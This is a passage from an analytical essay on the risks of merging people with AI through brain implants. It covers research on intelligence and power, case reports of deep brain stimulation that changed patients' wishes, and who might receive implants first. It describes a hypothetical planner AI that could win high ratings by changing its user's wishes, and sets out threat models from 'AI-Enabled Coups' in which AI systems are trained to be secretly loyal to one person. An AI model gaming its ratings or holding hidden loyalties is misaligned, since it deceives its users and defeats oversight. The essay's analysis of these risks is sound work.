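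So intelligence helped these students pursue their own long-term interests, which happened to match their partners'. An amplified Ruth would have no such reason to cooperate with other hospital managers if they could no longer help or hurt her hospital.

The results also give little guidance about people far above the normal range. The high scorers did well by sticking to a simple plan, and someone who already sticks to it perfectly can't improve by becoming cleverer. Extending the trend upward would therefore probably make amplification look safer than it is.

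### Playing against someone less able

The students in that experiment did not know how intelligent their partners were. An amplified person would know that nearly everyone else was less intelligent, and even a small difference of this kind can reduce trust.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran games with 430 people in Germany, 100 of whom played the same prisoner's dilemma. Some saw a line showing their own score on the reasoning test and roughly where their partner's score lay. Players who knew their partner had scored lower had almost 80% lower odds of cooperating in the first round than players who saw no scores, a drop in probability of about 12.5 percentage points. The drop was larger when the scores were further apart.

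In these first rounds, the higher scorers' distrust reduced their lower-scoring partners' earnings by about 2.3 points. The higher scorers themselves earned about the same as before.

In another game, the players earned nothing unless they settled on one of two outcomes, and each preferred a different one. Players who knew they had the higher score pushed harder for the outcome they preferred, but didn't get it any more often. When the researchers made the worse share much smaller, these players became more willing to give way. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the stronger players expected weaker players to resist when they had more to lose.

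The players with higher intelligence scores may have held back because the lower-scoring players could still spoil the outcome for both. This is only a guess, and 100 people is a small sample for the prisoner's dilemma. Both players in these games also had the same power, whereas a merged person might have far more power as well as more intelligence. Things could therefore probably go worse for the weaker side than these experiments suggest.

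### Intelligence and one-sided thinking

Even someone who means well can do harm by judging evidence unfairly. Myside bias is the tendency to favor one's own side when weighing evidence. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a 2013 review by Keith Stanovich and colleagues, reports that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence.

In one of their experiments, people read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. A second group read the same figures about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The more intelligent participants were just as biased as the rest. Stanovich and his colleagues also examined 15 other opinions on which people favored their own side, and the more intelligent people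 were no less biased on any of them.

Most participants in this research were university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population. That makes a real connection harder to detect, so intelligence may help somewhat more than the results suggest. It does help when people are told to set their opinions aside, for instance in a logic puzzle with a false premise. Intelligence seems to give people the ability to reason fairly, but not the habit. Other kinds of rational thinking are more closely related to intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that scores on tests of rationality and intelligence tend to rise together.

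Worse, a well-known experiment, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), seemed to show that good reasoners are more biased about politics because they are better at defending their side. The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an imaginary study. Suppose that 220 of 300 people who used a skin cream got better, compared with 100 of 120 who did not. Only 73% of the users improved, compared with 83% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 220 is more than 100. People with good number skills were much better at reading the table correctly. When the researchers presented the same sort of table as a study of a gun ban, Democrats and Republicans drew different conclusions, and those with the best number skills disagreed the most.

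Later attempts to repeat this have mostly failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The count is partly a matter of interpretation, because one of the six failures, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, claims to have reproduced the basic effect in 746 people. It found no extra disagreement, however, among those with the best number skills. Another of the six, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found hardly any difference between Democrats and Republicans on questions about the pandemic.

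In emails that Gelman (2018) published on his blog, Kahan argued that one study reporting a failure differed too much from his own in size and in the people it tested. Stagnaro's team therefore checked with a member of the original group that their sample was suitable, then tested 2,355 Americans on five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Those with better number skills were more accurate whichever side the answer favored, and politics affected them about as much as it affected everyone else.

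This result is more encouraging than Kahan's. More intelligence probably wouldn't make Ruth more partisan, and she would get more questions right. But it might not weaken her bias toward her own hospital.

### Power over other people's pay

Power is harder to study than intelligence, because people who seek it may differ from people who don't. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) therefore assigned power at random in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. In their first experiment, 162 Swiss business students became leaders and decided how much they and their followers would earn. The followers were in the same room but had no say and did not know who their leader was.

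A leader with one follower could leave the payments at 220 points for the leader and 190 for the follower, or give up 10 points so that the follower got 20 more. The leader could also gain 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180. Some had three followers instead of one. The chance that a leader would choose one of the two selfish options was:

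| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment had 168 leaders and lasted 15 rounds, in three stages of five. Beforehand, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the leaders learned this before they began. All the leaders started with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more followers, and in the third, the same 72 also received the very selfish option.

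Many leaders broke the standard they had just endorsed. Among those who had not called the selfish option responsible, 19% of leaders with extra power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 47% of leaders without extra power. The estimated chance that a leader with extra power would act selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while for leaders without extra power it stayed at about 14%.

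Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but power changed their behavior about as much as anyone else's. Bendahan and colleagues also measured intelligence, but they do not list it among the traits that predicted who became more selfish. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead and colleagues (2018) later proposed that power makes such people more narcissistic, and in particular more likely to feel entitled to special treatment. Dolan (2018) reports in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* that Mead and colleagues' study linked higher testosterone to entitlement and a willingness to exploit others.

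Power may have changed the leaders' characters less than these figures suggest. The fourth option gave leaders more power, but it also tempted them more. And when a leader took the ordinary selfish option, each follower lost 20 points if there were three of them, but 60 if there was only one. Some leaders may have become more selfish because each victim lost less. The result still isn't reassuring about amplified people, because they could also face larger temptations and spread the harm over many strangers.

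Because the stakes were small, the results could mislead in either direction. In the second experiment, 60 points were worth $1.20. Some students who would take that from an anonymous classmate would never ruin anyone's life. But an amplified person could gain far more than these leaders did, and some of the leaders who behaved well might have behaved badly for a much larger reward.

### Power outside the laboratory

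Politicians have much more power than students in an experiment. In *MPs for Sale?* (2009), Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller compared candidates who narrowly won seats in the British parliament after the Second World War with candidates who narrowly lost. Winning almost doubled the wealth that Conservatives left when they died, but made no clear difference for Labour candidates, even though office gave both groups an opportunity to make money. Much of the Conservatives' extra money seems to have come from legal outside jobs that being in parliament helped them get.

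How office-holders behave also depends on who can remove them. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used government audits of Brazilian towns and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than mayors who could not. Even mayors in their last term had to worry about auditors, courts and the press, but an amplified person with decisive power would not. Judging such a person by the conduct of real politicians would therefore probably understate the risk.

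The most famous demonstrations of what power does to people are much less reliable. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students who played guards humiliated students who played prisoners, and the psychologist Philip Zimbardo blamed the situation. The historian Thibault Le Texier later showed from the archives that the organizers had coached the guards to be harsh. When Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them. A 2010 study claimed that standing in a "power pose" changes people's hormones and makes them take more risks, but when Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this on 200 people in 2015, they found that the pose made people feel more powerful without changing their hormones or their risk-taking.

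These failures don't count against Bendahan's experiments, in which participants had real control over real payments. But they are a reason for other teams to repeat the work before anyone relies on the exact figures.

### Who gets power

If callous or manipulative people are more likely to gain power, the people in charge will be worse than average even if power corrupts nobody. The evidence that such people are more likely to gain power is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined many studies of psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of remorse. People with more of these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders.

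In a 2020 study, Cameron Anderson and colleagues tested more directly whether selfish, combative and manipulative people gain more power. They measured students' personalities and then, about 14 years later, how much power the same people had at work. The disagreeable ones had no more power than the others. Intimidating people helped them gain some, but being less generous and having fewer allies offset this.

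That is good news about ordinary workplaces, where most people need their colleagues' support to get ahead, but it may have little bearing on amplification. Someone who could become powerful by getting an implant would not need allies in the same way, so being ruthless might hold them back much less.

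## Patients whose wishes changed under brain stimulation

The leaders in Bendahan's experiments became more selfish when power gave them new temptations. An implant could change people more directly, by acting on the parts of the brain that make them want things. If Ruth's planner could do that, it would not have to tempt or persuade her. The closest evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, which doctors use mainly for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for severe psychiatric disorders.

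A surgeon places a thin electrode deep in the brain and runs a wire under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator, often just below the collarbone. The stimulator sends electrical pulses to the tissue around the electrode. From outside the body, a clinician sets the strength of the pulses and chooses which of the electrode's contacts to use. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a paper on measuring personality changes, lists two main advantages of the treatment: its effects are potentially reversible, and doctors can adjust it after the operation. Some newer devices record brain activity and use an algorithm to adjust the pulses in response.

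Brain stimulation pulses can affect circuits involved in mood and motivation as well as movement. Some patients' wishes have changed under stimulation, even though the pulses carry no thoughts.

### Individual patients

Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilizing drug did not help. When his doctors changed the settings, his judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between controlled these symptoms without impairing his judgment. Leentjens (2017) recalled that the margin between mania and immobility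 had shrunk as the disease advanced.

The man could live in a nursing home, bedridden and clear-headed, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move fairly well. When he was not receiving stimulation, his doctors considered him competent to decide, and he chose the ward. He entered it under a legal commitment he had agreed to in advance.

He may have accepted the mania only because he wanted to get out of bed, so his choice doesn't show that he preferred his manic self. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) writes that Kraemer thinks the decision had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, meaning roughly that the man wanted to feel like himself. Glannon discusses it as a question of autonomy. Richter finds Kraemer's reading somewhat speculative because it depends on one patient's testimony.

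Another patient wanted more stimulation than his doctor would give him. He was a 33-year-old German with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and severe anxiety, with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes his case. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety out of 10.

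| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him feeling roughly normal. The next day he asked to be a little happier for the next few weeks, because he had felt what 4 volts was like and wanted some of that feeling back. Synofzik refused, and the man eventually stopped coming to his checkups. His request is hard to dismiss as the effect of too much current, because he made it at a setting they had both considered sensible.

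*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports the third case, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself and discovered that it produced erotic sensations. According to a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged someone to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

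Drugs can have the same effect on people, so an electrode is not uniquely dangerous in this respect. The patient wanted the stimulation but also wanted to be free of it, and the device strengthened only the first wish.

When a change develops over months or years, doctors may struggle to tell whether the stimulation caused it. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) describes a faster change, in a patient whose doctors filmed him as they adjusted the settings. When they switched on an extra contact on the left side, he immediately became ecstatic, paced around the room, grabbed an examiner by the leg and waved his arms as if conducting an orchestra. His score on a questionnaire where higher scores mean a worse mood fell from 51 to −4, then returned to 46 when the doctors restored the old settings. This is good evidence that the stimulation caused the change,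 although it comes from one patient. He rated his excitement at only 5 out of 10, up from 2 or 3, which suggests that a patient's own report may understate how much his behavior has changed.

A changed wish can also be harmless. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe a 60-year-old man who suddenly developed a strong liking for Cash's music after doctors stimulated his nucleus accumbens. They were treating his OCD and did not intend to change his taste in music.

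### Feeling more or less like oneself

Interviews with larger groups are more mixed. In *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Frederic Gilbert and colleagues report interviews with 17 people who had received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Some felt estranged from themselves after the operation. Richter quotes patients from another study who felt "like a robot" or "like an electric doll".

For *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021), researchers interviewed patients and the relatives who cared for them. A few said the patient had become more impulsive, selfish, emotional or withdrawn. One relative said a man who had never cried at films now did so immediately. Some of these changes faded within months, while others lasted. Some were stronger versions of traits that had already appeared during the illness.

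People with psychiatric disorders may experience changes under brain stimulation as recovery. De Haan and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 patients with OCD and discuss how hard it is to define a change of personality in someone whose disorder has shaped their life for years. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) argues that such changes may be part of getting better, because patients with fewer obsessive thoughts can act more in line with their own desires. A woman who no longer spends her mornings checking the stove has different wishes, and she may reasonably regard them as her own and attribute the old ones to the disease.

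Patients sometimes endorse how stimulation has changed their motives, and they aren't necessarily confused when they do. But an outsider can't tell from the endorsement alone whether the device has removed something that was holding back the patient's own wishes or has replaced those wishes.

### How often it happens

Doctors publish striking cases because such cases are unusual. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles for *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* and argued that the claims went beyond the evidence. Ethicists were writing more and more about how stimulation changes personality, identity and the self, but few researchers had collected evidence from patients. Exaggeration also does harm if it frightens people away from a treatment that would help them. In *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease*,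 about 10% of the patients said that before surgery they had feared a change of personality, though a detailed talk with a clinician commonly resolved the fear.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that claims about stimulation changing personality should be scaled back but not abandoned. They agreed that ethicists should fit their claims to the evidence, and defended a role for philosophy in interpreting it.

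Parkinson's disease makes it harder to tell whether stimulation caused a change in a patient. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out that the disease and the drugs for it can also change mood, personality and thinking. A patient who becomes impulsive after surgery might have become impulsive without it. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (2025) found no significant difference in personality between patients who had stimulation and patients who took only drugs, though both groups differed from healthy people.

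*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025) reports apparently contrary results. Patients and their relatives said the patients had become less conscientious and more neurotic after treatment. But the electrodes can't be the whole explanation, because only 17 of the 32 participants had them. The other 15 had pumps that delivered a Parkinson's drug.

Recent reviews do not give a reliable rate for such changes. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) says that changes in personality and identity are "not the norm" and are typically mild and temporary. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024), a systematic review, lists mania and hypersexuality among the most common psychiatric problems after surgery for Parkinson's, but calls the psychiatric effects poorly understood. It also cites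 studies in which impulse control improved. Averages can hide these changes if some patients become more impulsive and others less so. Small studies can also miss rare effects. If 1 patient in 20 had a dramatic change, a study of 30 patients would have about a 21% chance of including none.

Gilbert and colleagues are probably right that ethicists made too much of a handful of cases. But the rate among patients is a poor guide to how often merging with an AI would change people's wishes. Clinicians who see a patient become manic usually try to reduce the effect, while a planner that benefited from a change in Ruth's wishes would have a reason to strengthen it.

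### Whose wishes should set the device

When a device changes what a person wants, somebody has to decide whether to set it by the old wishes or the new ones.

One advantage of the old wishes is that the device did not produce them. The doctors of the man with mania relied on this when they followed the decision he made while the stimulation was off. But illness may have strongly shaped a person's earlier wishes, as it did for the OCD patients. People may also be unable to imagine the state they are deciding about. Someone who has been depressed for 20 years may not know what it would be like to look forward to things.

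There is reason to follow a patient's new wishes, since the patient has to live with the setting and has usually experienced both states. But the setting may have produced the patient's approval of it. Suppose a man wants to stay calm when his stimulator is on low and elated when it is on high. He will approve of either setting once he has it, so his doctors learn only which one is on by asking him.

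Doctors could keep a setting only if the patient wants it both with the stimulation on and with it off. Richter notes that it is hard to say in which state they should seek consent, and asking in both would avoid the choice. The rule would protect the man who likes whichever setting he is on, since he would reject the high setting when calm. But it would also have blocked some treatments that patients were later glad of, because their illness would have led them to refuse. And it doesn't help when the unstimulated state is itself terrible, because a person who can't leave his bed may agree to almost anything that gets him out of it.

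A patient could instead decide beforehand how much say their later self should have. The woman with the thalamic electrode tried something like this when she asked for limits on her access to the stimulator, but the limits never lasted. A firmer arrangement might have helped her, but it would still put the earlier self in charge, and the earlier self might be wrong.

In practice, doctors often decide. Synofzik and his co-authors wrote that doctors need not go beyond established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks, and that patients don't calibrate their own heart pacemakers either. Frank objects that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. The doctors thought there was too little evidence that more happiness by electrode would benefit the patient, especially given the cost of the treatment, though they didn't consider it wrong in itself.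 A doctor is a useful judge here mainly because the stimulation doesn't act on the doctor's brain. This protection is limited because, as Frank points out, a patient with a standard, approved device could look for a more obliging doctor.

### When an algorithm chooses the setting

Devices that adjust themselves weaken this outside check. Richter discusses an imaginary patient, Cora, whose stimulator detects and treats her depression automatically. If she goes to a funeral, the device may register her sadness as a symptom and relieve it, because it cannot detect where she is. Even psychiatrists disagree about where grief ends and depression begins. Until 2013, their main diagnostic manual excluded bereaved people from the diagnosis of major depression.

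Richter suggests that the device should ask Cora before it stimulates her, but concedes that asking several times a day would be impractical. Developers might instead let it learn from her ratings, but then it could get high ratings by changing her, as Ruth's planner could with write access.

We don't know whether a link to an AI could change wishes in this way. Electrodes that affect motivation sit in or near circuits for reward, mood and movement, and a link that only sent information to the parts of the brain that handle language or vision might not affect a person's motives. The patients in these cases were also ill, and their illnesses may have made them more susceptible. But clinicians try a few settings in an afternoon, while an algorithm could try thousands and keep the ones that worked, without anyone understanding why.

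Suppose that after a year with such a link Ruth becomes enthusiastic about separate lists, and the hospital's board wonders whether the enthusiasm is hers. The board could ask her again with the link off. But by then she might be unable to do her job without it, which would give her a strong reason to say whatever got it switched back on. Switching it off also might not restore her old priorities. The patient on video calmed down as soon as the settings changed, but he had been elated for minutes, not a year. If the board had written down her priorities before the link was turned on, it could compare them with her present ones, but it would still have to decide whether the planner or a year's experience had changed her mind.

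## Who would be merged first: trials, money, armies and surveys

Patients receive deep brain stimulation because they are ill, and nearly everyone with a brain-computer interface is ill or injured. The fourth part of the objection is that if these devices ever became good enough for a merger, the first person to merge might gain a large advantage over people who had not. How much that matters depends on who the person is. Nobody is selecting people for a merger yet, but trial records, investments and military research show who gets implants now and who hopes to sell or use them later.

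### Who has implants now

Neuralink says more than 30 people have received its implant. *Restore independence through clinical trials*, the company's page for volunteers, invites people with severe speech impairment and people who cannot use their arms and legs because of ALS, a stroke or a spinal injury. The company pays for the device, surgery and travel, and participants may withdraw at any time. Ruth would not qualify because she is healthy. The speech trial's official record, reproduced on the website Syfrah, excludes healthy volunteers.

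In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to show a regulator that a product is safe and effective enough to sell. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quotes the company's claim that this is the first such trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) notes that the FDA has approved the trial but not the implant. According to Unwire.hk, participants must have ALS, little or no use of their hands, and a reliable caregiver, and must be available for about 24 months.

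Even if the trial succeeds, sales are years away. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a paper by the staff of a biotechnology commission that Congress created, says the FDA can take 12 to 18 months to review a new implant of this type. If the last participant joined at the end of 2027 and Neuralink waited the full 24 months before applying, approval would come between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031, probably only for people with ALS. The paper also says many implants fail after the first year, often because the signal degrades or the battery runs down.

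China is ahead in bringing implants to market. On March 13, 2026, its regulator approved NEO, a coin-sized device from the Shanghai company Neuracle, for people with spinal cord injuries. NEO sits on the brain's protective covering, detects when the patient tries to move a hand, and sends commands to a robotic glove. *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, says that doctors tested it on 32 patients before approval and performed the first commercial operation in July. A second Chinese company, NeuroXess, has entered fast-track review with another implant for restoring hand movement, according to *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026).

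These devices help people who badly need them. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) describes a man who uses his implant at home to talk and work without researchers present. But a glove that closes when someone tries to close their hand is only a small step toward a shared mind. The closest step so far is probably Neuralink's prototype link to Grok.

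### Who is paying

Investors have put a lot of money into companies that aim to do much more than treat paralysis. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with one of the larger first rounds of funding in the field. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites one report that it raised $252 million and another that put the figure at $250 million. The round valued the company at about $850 million, and a source told TechCrunch that OpenAI was the largest investor, according to *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs*.

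OpenAI's announcement describes brain interfaces as being for "anyone" and does not mention patients or disease. It says Altman is a co-founder of Merge Labs "in a personal capacity", but he also runs OpenAI, which is investing in Merge Labs and will work with it on the AI models it needs. If the plan succeeds, the same small group of people could be involved in making both the implant and the AI it connects to.

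Neuralink has been open about eventually wanting healthy customers. Carrier Management (2023) reported that Musk hoped implants would cure conditions from obesity to schizophrenia and also allow web browsing and telepathy. Fortune (2023) noted that he had consistently put brain injuries first. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, says Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for mental or physical enhancement once it has shown the device is safe.

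Neuralink's valuation also suggests that its backers expect more than one kind of customer. In 2025 the company raised $600 million at a valuation of $9 billion, according to Platt (2026). Roughly 30,000 Americans have ALS, so that valuation comes to about $300,000 for each of them. The backers may be counting on other patients, since many more people have spinal injuries or are blind. They could think the company is worth that much without believing that people will merge with AI.

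### Military research

Armies have a reason to want brain interfaces for healthy people. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a program called Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, or N3, and the next year it chose six teams to fund. The agency wanted a device that able-bodied service members could use without surgery and that could read from and write to many points in the brain at once. It suggested service members might use the device to control swarms of drones or defend computer networks. Al Emondi, who managed the program, argued that drones, AI and cyberattacks could make future conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing technology. Musk's argument about bandwidth is similar, but it concerns a runaway AI rather than an enemy army.

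Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021) with a planning office of the German armed forces. It covers drugs, genetic changes and powered suits as well as brain interfaces. It argues that the winners of future wars will be those who best combine people with machines, not necessarily those with the most advanced technology. It also suggests that national interest, rather than ethical argument, may eventually push countries into augmenting people. The document explores possibilities and does not set policy, but that prediction is plausible, because a government that thinks its rival is about to have faster soldiers will find it hard to wait for agreement on the ethics.

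A milder form of that pressure is already visible. NSCEB warns that China is overtaking the United States, mentions controlling drone swarms "at the speed of thought", and recommends simpler routes to market and faster trials. It says that a new neurological treatment has only a 5.9% chance of FDA approval, but that figure appears to come from a study of drugs, which may be a poor guide to devices. Several scientists told MIT Technology Review that people should be careful about treating Chinese and American work on implants as a race.

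No army is publicly known to have issued a brain interface to ordinary soldiers. The N3 program also aimed to develop interfaces that don't require surgery, which usually pick up weaker signals.

### What the public wants

In a survey conducted in November 2021 and published in 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. 20% said they would definitely or probably want such a chip themselves, and 78% said they would not.

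People were much happier with medical uses, and about 77% favored implants that would help paralyzed people move. Around six in ten said they would find a brain chip for faster thinking more acceptable if people could turn its effects on and off. 57% expected widespread use of such chips to widen the gap between richer and poorer Americans.

An earlier Pew survey of 4,726 adults, in 2016, found more interest, with 32% saying they would want a chip. Interest may have fallen, but the two surveys described the chip differently. The 2016 survey described one that would improve concentration as well as information processing, which may sound more appealing.

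Neither survey asked about joining one's mind to an AI system. Both also came before ChatGPT and before Neuralink had operated on anyone, so opinions may have changed a good deal. Attitudes may vary between countries too. Meicen Sun, an information scientist, told MIT Technology Review that Chinese patients tend to welcome the technology while Americans and Western Europeans feel an "ick factor", but this is one scholar's impression rather than a survey finding.

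Low enthusiasm would not prevent a merger. If a fifth of American adults wanted a chip, that would still be more than 50 million people, far more than anyone could operate on in the early years. The other four-fifths might come to feel they had little choice if, for example, hospitals hired only surgeons with implants.

### Four possible starting groups

The first people to merge with AI could plausibly be patients, rich people, soldiers or the staff of AI companies. The questions for each group are who would select the people, who would control the software, and who could stop those people from misusing what they had gained.

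| Group | Who selects them | Who controls the software | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Doctors and the company, under rules a regulator has approved | The company | The regulator, the hospital and the company |
| Rich buyers | Themselves | The seller | Regulators, unless the buyer goes abroad |
| Soldiers | Commanders | The armed forces and their contractors | Commanders, courts and the government |
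| AI company staff | Their employer | Their employer or a firm close to it | Outsiders, if they find out |

Patients are the most likely first group because doctors can justify the surgery. They are also the least worrying, since a person with advanced ALS is in no position to take over a government. The danger is to the patients themselves, because somebody else controls a device inside their heads. After Noland Arbaugh's operation, some of the implant's threads slipped out of place, leaving him with fewer working electrodes. According to Unwire.hk, Neuralink changed how it processed his signals and reported that his performance improved. The change helped him, but it shows that the company can alter what the implant does after surgery.

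A company can also take the device away or stop supporting it. In 2010 Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to feel that she and the device had become one. Few, if any, patients have come closer to Musk's "it's you". When the implant's maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she offered to buy the device, but surgeons removed it. Another company, Second Sight, stopped supporting its bionic eyes a few years ago, when more than 350 people had them. Some went blind again when their devices failed.

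Rich buyers would have more control over whether to have the surgery, and regulators would have less. In 2014 Phil Kennedy, a healthy American neurologist, went to Belize and had a surgeon put electrodes in his brain to study the signals that occur during speech. For a while afterwards he could not speak. Kennedy was a curious scientist, not a billionaire seeking power, but his trip shows that a determined person can get around the rules that protect trial volunteers. Even the richest buyer, though, still cannot buy an implant that makes people smarter.

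Soldiers may have the least freedom to refuse. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the FDA let the Pentagon give troops a drug without asking for their consent. The drug was meant to protect them against nerve gas, a use that was still experimental. Congress later required the president to approve any such waiver of consent. A commander who thought implants would save lives in battle might ask for one again. Soldiers can't easily use a military device for their own ends while their superiors are watching, but this is reassuring only if the superiors are trustworthy.

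The staff of AI companies look less likely to go first, since neither OpenAI nor xAI has announced a plan to implant its employees. But they would get the best AI first, and some of them believe that merging is humanity's best chance. Musk said in 2022 that he would one day have a Neuralink device. This is the only group in the table for which one organization could select the person, build the AI, run the implant and decide what to tell everyone else. If merging gave people a decisive advantage, outsiders would find this group the hardest to restrain.

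### How a small group might seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people take over a country. People who tried this in the past always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems could do all of this work, a leader would no longer need these people to cooperate.

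Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could go wrong. A head of state or a company's chief executive might insist on AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone inside a company might train AI systems to be secretly loyal to him, and those systems might then spread through the government and the army. Or a few people might have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover and develop weapons.

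The need for helpers has protected people by making coups hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a planned coup has an independent 1% chance of giving it away. With 1,000 people in the plot, the chance that nobody gives it away is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. With 20 people, it is about 82%. Real conspirators don't act independently, and a coup may succeed even after someone has talked, but a plot that needs only 20 people is still much harder to catch.

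None of this requires an implant. A general could type orders to an army of drones. A link might let him give them faster, but the drones' loyalty would be what made the coup possible.

Merging does make one part of the problem worse, because it would undermine some proposed safeguards against coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to test the systems for secret loyalties, and several groups to share access to the strongest ones. An AI that was part of the general could hardly refuse him, because on Musk's account it would not be a separate agent. Outsiders could not usefully test it for loyalty to him either, since that loyalty would be the purpose of the merger. The developers could still build in a refusal, but then the AI in the general's head would sometimes overrule him, and he would probably look for a different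 supplier.

Defenders of merging can answer that a general who already has a loyal army of drones needs no further help to stage a coup. That is true, but it makes the merger harmless only because the disaster has already happened. Before that point, a norm that no AI should serve just one person could prevent many coups, and people who wanted to merge would have to argue for an exception to it.

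### Implants and permanent dictatorship

In *A New X-Risk Factor* (2020), Jack Rafferty was less concerned with who might use an implant to gain power than with governments putting implants in their subjects. A totalitarian state tries to control what people think as well as what they do, but it has to rely on informers, censorship and fear. With devices that read and changed brain activity, it might detect disloyal thoughts and suppress them. Rafferty concluded that a dictatorship with this technology could last indefinitely, because opposition would end before it became visible.

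The argument depends on how such governments have ended. Some lost wars, and others fell when the people they relied on stopped obeying. In Romania in December 1989, the army changed sides and Nicolae Ceaușescu was dead within days. The economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union and China both became less oppressive after Stalin and Mao died and new leaders took over. Reliable control of people's thoughts could prevent the army from changing sides, and perhaps keep a reformer from becoming leader. It would not help much against a foreign army, so Rafferty's worst case also requires a state with no serious enemies left.

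Current devices are far from being able to do this. NEO has eight sensors, and nobody could use it to find out whether a patient likes the government. Brain stimulation has changed some patients' wishes, but nobody chose the new wishes in advance.

Rafferty's critics can also say that dictators have easier ways to keep control. North Korea's government has lasted since 1948 without reading anybody's brain, and a state with good AI could watch what everyone writes, buys and says without operating on them. This reply seems right for ordinary citizens, but a government would need implants only in the few thousand officers and guards whose disobedience could bring it down, and it could make the surgery a condition of promotion. If AI systems eventually replaced the guards, as in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario, even those implants would be unnecessary.

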